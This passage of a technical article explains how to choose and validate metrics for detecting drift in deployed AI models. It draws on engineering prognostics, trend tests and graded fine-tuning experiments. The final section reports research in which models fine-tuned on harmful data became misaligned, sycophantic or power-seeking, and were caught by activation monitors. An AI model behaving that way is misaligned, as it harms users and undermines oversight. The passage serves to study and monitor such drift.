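Errors that persist from one reading to the next (autocorrelated errors) can look like a trend. The extreme case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A refusal rate could behave this way if a provider made frequent small updates that each raised or lowered the rate by chance. The rate would really change, but nothing would be driving it in one direction, and its past changes would not help predict the effect of the next update.

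*Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) showed that a straight line fitted to a trendless random walk explains about 44% of its variance on average, however long the series, which corresponds to a correlation with time of about 0.66. More readings reduce the chance correlation when the noise is independent, from 0.16 for 26 readings to 0.06 for 182, but not when the noise is a random walk. Step counting is vulnerable too, since a random walk of 26 readings gets an average score of 0.16, higher than the real drift in the example.

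Smoothing can turn independent noise into a random walk. Take a 13-week moving average of the 26 weekly readings, which leaves 14 smoothed values. Each step between them is

$$\bar y_{t+1}-\bar y_t=\frac{y_{t+13}-y_t}{13},$$

so the smoothed curve compares readings a quarter of a year apart. This helps with real drift, raising the expected step-counting score from 0.09 to 0.87, and is a good reason to follow Coble and Hines's advice to smooth. But it also raises the flat series from 0.10 to 0.23. If the original readings are pure noise, no two of the 13 steps share a reading, so the smoothed values form an exact random walk. By Nelson and Kang's result, time would then explain about 44% of their variance. A team that scores smoothed curves, as Sun and colleagues did, has to compare its scores with those of equally smoothed noise.

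The 2009 version of trendability has a different weakness, which is that it can score pure noise almost as high as a shared trend. It gives a high score when all units have similar shares of rising steps and of upward bends, and in pure noise both shares are close to one half in every unit. For units with 26 readings of pure noise each, the two shares have standard deviations of about 0.06, which gives a trendability of about 0.92. Coble and Hines's "noisy" curves, which rose together, scored 0.935.

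With fewer readings, pure noise can score higher than real drift. The three fine-tuned copies in the earlier example all gave more and more harmful answers, and they scored 0.72 on six readings each. Three copies whose readings were only noise would average about 0.80. The MathWorks version, which takes the weakest correlation between any two units, avoids this error because independent noise in different units is uncorrelated on average.

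### Null tests and reference scores

A null test measures noise directly. Kaplan ran every probe twice on each of 40 model configurations and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference was zero, and any bias in the automatic grader affected both sets equally. On the self-interest questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

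The two measurements should be as far apart in time as the readings the team later wants to compare. Two samples taken minutes apart on one server capture the randomness of the answers but miss anything that varies by day or by machine. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. A team that expects its provider to move requests between machines also needs to include that variation in its null test.

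Criteria such as monotonicity are computed over a whole series, so one pair of measurements is not enough. The team needs a reference distribution, which is the range of scores that unchanged models produce. To build one, it measures a fixed model as many times as it will measure the deployed one, with the same interval, probes and smoothing, and computes the criterion. It repeats this for many series, or simulates them from the measured noise. A candidate metric's score of 0.3 is meaningful only if few of the unchanged series score that high. A simulation has to reproduce the autocorrelation of the noise as well as its size. Shuffling the fixed model's readings removes daily cycles and slow fluctuations, which makes the reference scores too low.

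Distance metrics need this most, because they are positive even when nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues could not know when a provider had really changed a model, so they flagged a change only when their distance $S$ was large both in absolute terms and relative to the same endpoint's recent history. They summarised that history with a running mean and standard deviation over 100 samples. They found 37 suspected changes this way. The rule keeps naturally noisy endpoints from causing false detections, but it suits sudden changes better than slow ones. Gradual drift could raise $S$ a little in every comparison and so become part of the history that new values are compared with.

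### Rank tests for trend

When a team has one history and no unchanged model to compare it with, a statistical test can stand in for the reference distribution. The Mann-Kendall test compares every pair of readings, not just neighbours. It counts the pairs in which the later reading is higher, subtracts those in which it is lower, and calls the result $S$ (unrelated to Chauvin's distance). If the readings are independent and have no trend, $S$ averages zero and has variance

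$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\frac{n(n-1)(2n+5)}{18}.$$

In the example with 26 weekly readings, the standard deviation of $S$ is 45 and the drift gives an expected $S$ of about 198, which is 4.4 standard deviations from zero. The step count for the same drift is only 0.8 standard deviations from zero. The difference comes from the distant pairs, since readings 13 weeks apart are in the right order about 94% of the time, compared with 55% for readings one week apart.

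The variance formula doesn't hold for autocorrelated readings. Butler (2015), in *Mann-Kendall for autocorrelated data*, generated 100 autocorrelated readings with no trend, and the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00007, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a trend. Butler then applied Hamed and Rao's correction, which subtracts an estimated trend, measures the autocorrelation in the ranks of what remains, and increases the variance of $S$ accordingly. The 100 readings carried about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the p-value rose to 0.033, still below the usual 5% threshold.

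Another approach, prewhitening, removes the autocorrelation before the test by subtracting a fraction of the previous reading from each reading. Collaud Coen, Andrews and colleagues (2020) compared several versions on atmospheric data in *Effects of the prewhitening method, the time granularity, and the time segmentation*. The simplest version produces few false trends but also misses real ones, because a real trend inflates the estimated autocorrelation and the procedure then removes part of the trend. Taking out the trend first lets the test find real trends again but brings back false ones. Collaud Coen and colleagues propose accepting a trend only if the test detects it with both versions.

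They also warn that averaging into longer periods does not guarantee independence and can change the result, depending on where the periods begin. A team that replaces weekly scores with monthly ones should still check the monthly scores for autocorrelation. In simulated series of satellite images, *On the performances of trend and change-point detection methods* found that Mann-Kendall tests corrected for autocorrelation gave fewer false positives but lost much of their power to detect real trends. A monitoring team that uses a corrected test would therefore need more months of data to detect a slow drift.

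### The smallest drift a metric can detect

A candidate metric may score well and still be unable to detect the drift that matters. Its minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. In a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, a change counts as detected when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Kaplan notes that detecting the change 90% of the time requires a drift 1.16 times as large, and that halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

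Rare behaviours are expensive to monitor for this reason. Kaplan asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning would be a real change. With $n$ independent replies from each version of the model, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.004\times0.996+0.009\times0.991}{n}}.$$

Detecting the difference of 0.005 takes about 4,000 replies per version, the $n$ at which 2.8 standard errors equal 0.005. With 1,000 replies each, the versions would give about four and nine misaligned answers, and the minimum detectable drift would be 0.01, twice that difference.

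The replies also have to be independent, and replies to paraphrases of the same question are not. Kaplan therefore computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. If replies to paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 paraphrases in his self-interest set would provide about as much information as 51 independent probes (180/(1 + 5 × 0.5)).

A rule of thumb for the number of repeats is unlikely to apply across metrics. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines how often to repeat a prompt when checking which brands chatbots recommend. Żatuchin withdrew his original fixed numbers after finding that they came from synthetic data. In the corrected results, five runs were ample for telling 250 different questions apart (a reliability of 0.96 out of 1) but too few for telling apart five versions of one question (0.27). He now recommends a pilot for each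 study. The evidence covers only brand names, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells the method, but a pilot takes little effort and also serves as a null test.

For gradual drift, the whole series gives a much smaller minimum detectable drift than its two ends. In the example with 3 points of noise, comparing only the first and last of the 26 weekly readings has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the true change would have to reach about 12 points. A straight line fitted to all 26 readings has a slope with standard error

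$$SE(b)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}=0.078 \text{ points per week}.$$

The minimum detectable drift is then about 0.22 points a week, or 5.5 points over the whole period. If the noise were as autocorrelated as in Butler's example, the total would nearly double to about 10 points.

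## How are candidate metrics ranked and combined?

A team that can measure a dozen metrics on a deployed model still has to decide which of them to rely on. In the procedure that Coble and Hines proposed, the team lists its candidates, smooths each series of readings, scores every candidate on the three criteria and adds up the scores:

$$\text{fitness}=a\cdot\text{monotonicity}+b\cdot\text{prognosability}+c\cdot\text{trendability}.$$

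The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each criterion counts. If all three equal one, a perfect metric scores 3. The team can then track the candidate with the highest fitness, or it can build a new metric from several candidates,

$$z_t=w_1x_{1,t}+w_2x_{2,t}+\dots+w_kx_{k,t},$$

and score $z$ like any other candidate. Here $x_{j,t}$ is the reading of metric $j$ at time $t$ and $w_j$ is its coefficient. A negative coefficient allows a metric that falls during drift, such as accuracy, to reinforce one that rises, such as the share of harmful answers.

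*Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), a paper on industrial robots, measures monotonicity by rank correlation with time, which removes the need for smoothing. Coble and Hines suggest adding a large penalty for curves that flatten out near failure, because it is hard to estimate when a nearly flat curve will reach the failure level.

### The turbofan engines

Coble and Hines tried the procedure on simulated turbofan engines from a 2008 competition. The data covered 218 engines from normal running to failure. They used eleven variables: the readings from ten of the 21 sensors, which seemed to change with time, and an indicator of operating conditions. For each variable, a model estimated the reading a healthy engine would give, and the difference between the actual reading and this estimate (the residual) became a candidate metric. An AI team could build a similar residual by taking the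 week's refusal rate and subtracting the rate expected for that week's mix of requests.

After several weeks of expert analysis, Coble and Hines picked six of the eleven residuals and added them together. They also used a genetic algorithm to search for the best coefficients for all eleven. This kind of algorithm starts with many random sets of coefficients, keeps the sets with the highest fitness, mixes and alters them, and repeats. The fitness score gave all three criteria equal weight.

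| Candidate | Monotonicity | Prognosability | Trendability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five residuals left out of the sum | 0.43–0.71 | 0.28–0.38 | 0.61–0.76 | 1.55–1.72 |
| Six residuals in the sum | 0.61–0.84 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.75–0.78 | 2.06–2.46 |
| Sum built by hand | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 2.57 |
| Combination found by the algorithm | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 2.65 |

The hand-built sum outscored every residual in it. Adding metrics reduces noise: if $k$ metrics drift equally and have equally large, independent noise, their sum has $k$ times the drift but only $\sqrt{k}$ times the noise. Six such metrics would cut the minimum detectable drift by a factor of 2.4. The gain is smaller when the metrics share their errors, as behaviour scores from a single AI grader may do. If the errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be

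$$\sqrt{\frac{6}{1+5\times0.5}}=1.3.$$

The hand-built sum did less well at predicting how long engines would last. Most of the 259 test estimates were within a few per cent of the truth, but a few were so far off that the mean absolute error was nearly 100%. If 250 estimates were off by 3%, for example, the other nine would have to be off by about 2,800% on average. The total of 2.57 out of 3 did not indicate this problem. One possible reason is that the criteria use complete histories, whereas predictions are made from the early part, when the curve may barely have begun to rise.

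Coble and Hines report that the algorithm's combination predicted better, but they show this in a plot and don't give the errors as numbers. They considered the time saved the main benefit in this example. The search took about an hour of computing and a fraction of an hour of human work.

### How the weights decide the order

In the turbofan data, one residual scored highest on all three criteria, so it is the best single residual however the criteria are weighted. Usually the candidates have different strengths, so the weights can affect which one ranks first. *Domain-Adaptive Health Indicator Learning with Degradation-Stage Synchronized Sampling and Cross-Domain Autoencoder* (Choo, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of building a wear indicator for bearings. Following an earlier review, it gives monotonicity a weight of 0.4, and robustness and correlation with time 0.3 each.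 Sun and colleagues weight the same three criteria equally.

On one of the test bearings, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues came first with a weighted score of 0.737, just ahead of Choo's own method at 0.731. Choo's method was slightly more monotone and more robust, but less correlated with time. Moving a tenth of the total weight from correlation to monotonicity (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) reverses the order, with Chen's method at 0.703 and Choo's at 0.709. On another bearing, the winner depends much less on the weights. Choo's method scored 0.77, and the most monotone of the six methods scored 0.69. Their order would change only if monotonicity carried about two-thirds of the weight, with the rest split equally. A team that publishes a ranking should therefore say how far the weights can move before the winner changes.

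Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Across the eleven turbofan residuals, prognosability varied by 0.56 and trendability by only 0.17, so prognosability largely determined the ranking. The six residuals that Coble and Hines kept are the six with the highest prognosability.

Rescaling the scores can even out their influence, but a single outlier can distort the result. In *A Framework to Rank Prognostics Health Indicators with Application to Brake Rotors*, Kazemi, Du and Sadjadi ranked hundreds of indicators at General Motors. When they rescaled the monotonicity penalties to between zero and one, one indicator with a penalty of 50 pushed nearly all the others up to a perfect score. They instead gave the worst third a score of zero and spread the rest between zero and one. An AI team could have the same problem if one metric were far noisier than the others.

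### Minimum thresholds and unbeaten candidates

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The team can instead require a minimum score on every criterion, or keep every candidate that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The unbeaten candidates form the Pareto front. The invented scores below show how much the choice of method can matter.

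| Candidate metric | Monotonicity | Prognosability | Trendability | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on a probe set | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Refusal rate | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Graded sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Answer length | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The harmful-answer metric ranks first with equal weights, and refusal rate ranks first when monotonicity counts for more. If the team requires at least 0.65 on every criterion, only graded sycophancy passes. No set of weights would rank graded sycophancy first, because a weighted average of the harmful-answer scores (63%) and refusal scores (37%) is higher on all three criteria. Keeping every metric that no other single metric dominates removes only answer length.

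Thresholds work best when they are justified. Kazemi and colleagues first discarded every indicator whose readings depended on tyre type, tyre pressure or passenger weight, then ranked the remaining 264 by the average of five scores. An AI team could likewise drop any metric that changes with the server or the time of day. It could also require a metric's minimum detectable drift to be smaller than the smallest change the team would act on, and its score on each criterion to be higher than the scores an unchanged model produces.

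In *Assessing the Impact of Metrics on the Choice of Prognostic Methodologies*, Bieber, Verhagen and Santos (2024) base an error tolerance for aircraft failure predictions on the time needed to schedule maintenance, which is 40 flight cycles. One of their metrics measures how long before failure a method's estimates come within that tolerance and stay there. They search for combinations of methods that no other combination beats, then compare the results with limits set by the user.

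The Pareto front avoids arbitrary weights and thresholds, but it removes fewer candidates as criteria are added. If 20 candidates had independent random scores, about seven would remain unbeaten on three criteria and about 14 on five. The front also keeps any candidate with the single highest score on one criterion, even if its other scores are poor. In the brake study, the indicator with the best linearity ranked only 55th overall. It is reasonable to apply the thresholds first, then remove the beaten candidates, and use weights only if too many are left.

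### High scores and poor predictions

None of these methods helps if the criteria give high scores to the wrong metrics. In *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis*, Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa (2025) expected monotone indicators of bearing wear to predict remaining life well, but found that they often did not.

They built eight indicators from vibration recordings, covering four parts of the bearing in two directions. Each indicator was the vibration near the frequencies at which damage to that part shows up, minus a share of the vibration in a wider band around them. Three settings controlled the widths of the bands and the size of the share. A genetic algorithm tried 7,750 combinations of settings over 155 rounds. It scored each combination on the error of a model that predicted remaining life from the eight indicators, on the indicators' average rank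 correlation with time, and on their smoothness.

Among the unbeaten combinations, high monotonicity tended to go with poor predictions of remaining life. This may be because ordinary monotonicity scores would penalise useful indicators such as the one for the bearing's cage, which was informative throughout the bearing's life but was noisy and roughly triangular, rising and then falling. A single reading from such a curve could come from either side of the peak, but recent readings can show which side the bearing is on. When Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa also gave the prediction model the two previous sets of readings, its error on the training data fell by about half.

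This is weak evidence against monotonicity in general. The prediction model learned from a single bearing, and the researchers, who describe the work as preliminary, judged the conflict between the two goals from plots without reporting a correlation. The plots also exaggerate the conflict because they show only the unbeaten combinations, which form the Pareto front. A combination that was poor on both monotonicity and prediction could stay on the front only by being unusually smooth, so most such combinations would be missing. The two goals could therefore look opposed on the front even if they improved together across all 7,750 combinations. The study does show that choosing the most monotone indicators can reduce prediction accuracy.

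Defenders of the criteria could reply that monotonicity was never meant to replace a test of prediction. Coble and Hines's paper supports this, since they tested both of their combinations by predicting remaining life and wrote that a study of prediction performance would show how much the weights matter. Bieber and colleagues go further, arguing that the only real test of whether data suit prediction is to try to train a model on them. They add that machine learning can sometimes detect a coming failure when no deterioration is visible in the data.

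The reply is persuasive, but it means that a high score only justifies putting a metric on a shortlist. The final choice should depend on how well the metric works. For an AI model, the test might be whether a cheap weekly metric predicts the result of an expensive human review three months later.

Criteria that compare a metric with the damage itself come closer to such a test. Kazemi and colleagues used more than 2,000 road tests and 25 brake rotors that they had machined to known faults. They scored the indicators against measured variation in rotor thickness instead of time, and the top indicators also best separated healthy rotors from worn ones. Bajarunas and colleagues add a fourth criterion to the usual three, based on the mutual information $I$ between the health index and remaining life. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other,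 so a curve that rises and falls can still score well. They convert it to a score between zero and one with $1-e^{-I}$ and average over the units. An AI team could use this criterion only after deciding what counts as failure and observing some failures.

### Overfitting a combination to a few histories

A combined metric can score well merely because an algorithm fitted its coefficients to the histories that it is scored on. Suppose a developer has $M$ fine-tuned copies of a model and $k$ candidate metrics, and looks for coefficients that give every copy the same combined value at failure:

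$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,x_{ij}^{\text{fail}}=1\qquad\text{for every copy } i=1,\dots,M.$$

These are $M$ equations with $k$ unknowns. If there are at least as many metrics as copies, they almost always have an exact solution, even when every reading is noise. The failure values then have no spread and prognosability is a perfect 1. The same coefficients would produce only more noise on many new copies, and prognosability would be near 0.41.

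Fitting the coefficients also inflates the combined metric's correlation with time. If $k$ metrics contain only independent noise, their best linear combination explains on average $k/(n-1)$ of the variance in time over $n$ readings. With 11 metrics and 26 weekly readings, it explains 44%, which is a correlation of about 0.66.

Choosing the best of many single metrics has a milder version of the same problem. About 4% of flat series with 26 readings get a step-counting score of 0.28 or more. Among 20 unrelated flat metrics, there is a more than 50% chance that at least one scores that high, and the highest would top the ranking.

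The usual safeguard is to fit the coefficients on some units and score the combination on others. A developer with six fine-tuned copies could fit on three, score on the other three, and then swap the groups. The developer has to hold out whole copies, because readings from the same copy share its peculiarities. The held-out copies should also not be used to choose the candidates, the smoothing or the weights. A team with one deployed model can fit on earlier months and score on later ones, but this cannot show whether the combination would work on another model.

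Such combinations are sometimes based on very little data, as in one set of experiments on electric motors. Barbieri, Hines and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor-Based Degradation Prediction and Prognostics for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, wore out ten motors with repeated heat and humidity, and five of them deteriorated in a similar way. They combined features of the motors' signals using either a genetic algorithm or ordinary least squares, a standard method of fitting a line. Least squares did better on average, but the genetic algorithm produced the best single model, whose error averaged under 5% near the end of life. Overfitting could explain this, because a more flexible search can do very well on one motor and badly on the next, but five motors are too few to tell.

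Choo and colleagues scored their indicators on bearings that they had kept out of training, and the results still depended heavily on which bearings they had used for training. In one test, the indicator's correlation with time was 0.89 when the method learned the course of wear from two bearings run under different conditions from the test bearing. The correlation fell to 0.36 when the method learned from a single bearing run under a third set of conditions. Robustness rose from 0.81 to 0.97, so the weighted score fell less sharply, from 0.82 to 0.61. A team that looked only at the weighted score would have underestimated how much of the trend had disappeared.

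An AI team with only a few copies may do better to take a plain average of its metrics than to fit coefficients. It would first put the metrics on a common scale and reverse those that should fall during drift. Coble and Hines's unweighted sum improved on the best single residual by 0.11 points, more than half of the genetic algorithm's 0.19-point improvement. The team would still need held-out copies to check its choice of metrics.

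## How can candidates be tested on drift of known size?

A team that has no failed copies of its model can make some by deliberately changing the model in steps of increasing strength. It records every candidate metric after each step. Because the team sets the strength of each change, it knows what order the readings should follow and can drop any metric whose readings don't follow it.

### Designing a graded test

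The team first has to decide what to change. TinyChange, a benchmark by Chauvin and colleagues, turns one language model into 58 altered versions. Some are fine-tuned in the ordinary way and some with LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains a small set of added weights. Others have a share of their weights removed (pruning) or random noise added to every weight. The amount of each alteration grows by powers of two, for instance from 1 to 512 fine-tuning steps.

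Chauvin and colleagues compared three detection methods on five models. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Comparing 50-token answers reached an AUC of 0.9 only when pruning had removed half the weights. A test of 100 algebra questions reached 0.9 when a sixteenth of the weights were removed. Their own log-probability distance reached it when about a thousandth were removed, the smallest amount in the benchmark. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning.

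The LoRA result arises partly because dose was measured in training steps. In the smallest of the five models, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A metric that looks insensitive to one kind of change may therefore only have been tested on a smaller dose of it. The team should record a second measure of dose, such as the distance the weights have moved.

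The same care is needed when the team alters the questions instead of the model. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, with five levels of each. For most types of alteration, she measured how far each new text differed from the original and assigned its level from that measurement, not from the level she had requested. One type consists of questions that have no answer. Its five levels are five different kinds of question, so there is no reason to expect a metric to rise steadily across them.

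The number of doses matters because a useless metric can look monotone by luck. If a metric does not respond at all, its readings at $k$ doses fall in random order, and the chance that they happen to rise every time or fall every time is

$$P=\frac{2}{k!}.$$

A useless metric has a one in three chance of rising or falling at every step across three doses of drift, and a one in 60 chance across five. A team that tries 20 useless metrics at five doses has a 29% chance of finding at least one that looks perfect. More doses reduce this risk, but they also bring neighbouring doses closer together, so noise is more likely to make a good metric change direction between them.

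Repeating the measurement shows how much the answers vary, and repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed shows how much the damage varies. Some repeats should be null tests at dose zero. Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 of these on each original model. The team should also measure the doses in random order. Otherwise, a slow change in the server during the study could produce a trend that matches the dose.

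Two further precautions test what a metric responds to. First, the team can train control copies for just as long on harmless data. A metric that rises as much in these controls as in the deliberately drifted copies is tracking the amount of training and is of little use for measuring harm. Second, the team can hold out every example of one kind of change, choose and calibrate the metrics on the other kinds, and check whether they still work on the one held out.

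### Filtering the measures of a radio network

A graded test has been used to choose metrics in a mobile network. Before a base station can decode a phone's signal, it has to estimate how the signal was distorted on the way. *ARCHES* (Neasamoni Santhi, Villa and colleagues, 2026) runs a conventional estimator alongside a neural network. The neural network raised median throughput by 5% to 7% but took about 85 times as long to compute. A small program chooses between the two estimators based on the station's routine performance measures, so it needs measures that reflect the quality of the estimate.

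They chose these measures in three stages. In the first, they added noise to the output of the conventional estimator, with the neural network left out:

$$\hat H_{\text{noisy}}=\hat H+\rho\,\overline{|\hat H|}\,z.$$

Here $\hat H$ is the estimate, $\overline{|\hat H|}$ is its average size, $z$ is random noise of unit variance, and $\rho$ is the dose. They tested 21 doses, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. In the second stage they kept only measures with a consistent, monotone trend, but they described this requirement in words and gave no minimum score. In the third stage they looked for duplicates. Six measures, including the size of the data blocks and the coding scheme, had pairwise correlations above 0.8, and of these six they kept only the coding scheme.

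Ten measures remained: throughput at three points in the system, bytes received at two, the signal-to-noise ratio, the coding scheme, packet length, a flag that marks new data, and received signal power.

Received power shows how a metric can pass such a test for the wrong reason. The station computes it from the channel estimate, so the injected noise adds directly to it:

$$P\approx P_{\text{clean}}+\sigma^2,$$

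where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Power therefore rose with the dose while the other measures fell. In live trials it was about the same for both estimators, which Neasamoni Santhi and colleagues explain by its dependence on the received signal and not on the quality of the estimate. Answer length could mislead an AI team in the same way if the harmful examples in the fine-tuning data happened to be long.

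A monotone measure can also be insensitive at low doses, where sensitivity matters most. Block size and signal-to-noise ratio are both monotone, but they hardly moved at low doses and then dropped sharply in the middle of the range. Neither would give much early warning of a slow decline.

The final program is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests on the measures. One throughput measure accounts for 94% of its decisions by the usual index of importance, and two others account for nearly all the rest. The other seven may still be useful, because a tree two levels deep has room for only three tests. More encouragingly, the tree also worked under a different kind of change. Neasamoni Santhi and colleagues trained and tested it on live signals with and without interference from a neighbouring cell, and it classified 99.66% of the test cases correctly.

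### Three distances with nearly equal correlations

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, used finer steps to test 26 sentence embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. He added random noise at 51 levels, from 0 to 0.5, and at each level measured how accurately a simple classifier could tell positive from negative sentences and how far the lists had moved.

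He used three distances. Shesha, his own method, computes the distance between every pair of sentences before and after the noise, then takes one minus the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares patterns of similarity but gives most weight to the directions in which the sentences vary most. Procrustes distance rotates one set of lists onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch.

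Shesha, CKA and Procrustes have nearly equal rank correlations with the loss of accuracy, at 0.927, 0.937 and 0.935. On 15 causal language models, which generate text by predicting the next token, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903. These small differences do not justify choosing one metric over another, because CKA ranked highest in the first set of results and Shesha in the second.

The averages over the 26 embedding models show what the correlations conceal.

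| Noise level | Accuracy drop (%) | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 |
| 0.30 | 9.4 | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.484 |
| 0.50 | 22.5 | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.716 |

A rank correlation uses only the order of the readings, so any two metrics that rise with each larger dose of noise have the same rank correlation with accuracy loss, however different their curves. The correlation is also high partly because the noise increases both the metric and the accuracy loss. Almost anything that grows with the noise would correlate strongly with accuracy loss, including the noise level itself.

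When Raju counted a distance above 5% as a detection, Procrustes reacted at an average noise level of 0.040, Shesha at 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. Shesha reacted before CKA in 19 of the 26 models and at the same level in the other seven. Procrustes paid for its speed with false alarms. Among models altered with LoRA whose accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, it exceeded the threshold in 44% of cases, against 7.3% for each of the others. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha.)

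Much of this difference comes from applying the same threshold to three metrics with different scales. A team could instead set a separate threshold for each metric so that all of them raise false alarms equally often. When Raju did this on the LoRA-altered models, the gap shrank. At a 5% false alarm rate, Shesha detected 90.2% of the real degradations and Procrustes detected 85.4%. The AUCs were 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

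Whether an alarm is false or early also depends on how the deployed model changes afterwards, which a graded test cannot show. At a noise level of 0.05, for example, Procrustes has already passed 5% while accuracy is still intact. That alarm is an early warning if the noise keeps growing, but a false alarm if it stops there.

Raju's LoRA tests suggest that a larger intended change may not always produce more drift. He raised the rank, which sets how many weights LoRA adds, from 1 to 64 in seven steps and reports that drift increased monotonically. In his table, however, all three distances are lower at rank 8 than at rank 4, with Shesha falling from 0.047 to 0.029. Because all three fall together, it is more likely that the model changed less than the higher rank suggests than that every metric missed the change. Repeat runs at those two ranks would test this.

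### Seven directions inside a model

Harmful training data is the natural way to introduce safety drift in measured amounts, because random noise damages a model without making it malicious. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights on narrow sets of bad examples and checked for harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. For their metrics, they measured the models' internal activations.

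They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for the opposite, and combined every prompt with 30 questions. That gives 150 activations on each side. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

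$$\mathbf d_t=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}\rVert}.$$

During fine-tuning they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that moment, every ten steps. They gave each checkpoint the same 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and computed how far the average had moved along each direction since the start:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\left(\bar{\mathbf h}^{(k)}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{(0)}\right)\cdot\mathbf d_t.$$

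The seven values describe the drift at checkpoint $k$. To turn them into a warning, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the share of answers to 72 open questions that GPT-4o graded as misaligned. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous when that share exceeded 6%.

They fitted the forest on four datasets: insecure code, a mixture in which some harmful requests were granted, bad medical advice, and school mathematics as a harmless control. They held out three more: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation. With three random seeds for each model and dataset, the held-out runs produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

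The datasets' intended effects were a poor guide to how much drift they caused. The number sequences were meant to cause misalignment but did not, while the mathematics control pushed some of Mistral's checkpoints over the 6% threshold. A team therefore has to measure the behaviour in its control runs too.

The table compares metrics by the share of dangerous checkpoints they missed and the share of safe ones they flagged. Each row uses a random forest.

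| What the forest was given | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one combined direction | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven directions unrelated to safety, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters as well as their number. The first row shows the best of three fitting methods, and a linear fit to the same seven values missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones. The labels are also noisy near the threshold between safe and dangerous. With 72 answers and a true rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.8 points, and a single answer can change a checkpoint's label.

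Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched control. They took a dataset of reckless advice on extreme sports, had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to every question, and trained separate copies of the models on each version. Training on the harmless answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, and Qwen 65% as far. A metric that measures only the size of the movement would rank these harmless copies close to the harmful ones. However, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% in every harmless run and reached between 7.4% and 26.4% in the dangerous runs. The forest missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

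The method did worse when a whole kind of change was held out. Two of the three held-out datasets consist of bad advice, as does the medical data used for fitting, so Nghiem and colleagues repeated the test after removing all three advice datasets from the fitting data and adding extreme sports. The share missed was 7.6%, and it rose to 68% when they excluded extreme sports too. In three of the four models, the forest then missed every dangerous checkpoint.

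That failure reflects the limits of the random forest more than a flaw in the seven directions. A random forest predicts an average of values it saw during fitting. For Qwen and Gemma, no checkpoint in the reduced set exceeded 6%, so the forest could not have predicted a higher value, however far the activations moved. Llama had only three checkpoints above 6%. A team that calibrates a metric this way needs examples of real failure in its graded series.

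### From dose to time

A graded test shows how a metric responds to a dose. A deployed model drifts over time, and nobody sets the dose. The two are connected by

$$M(t)=f(d(t))+\varepsilon_t,$$

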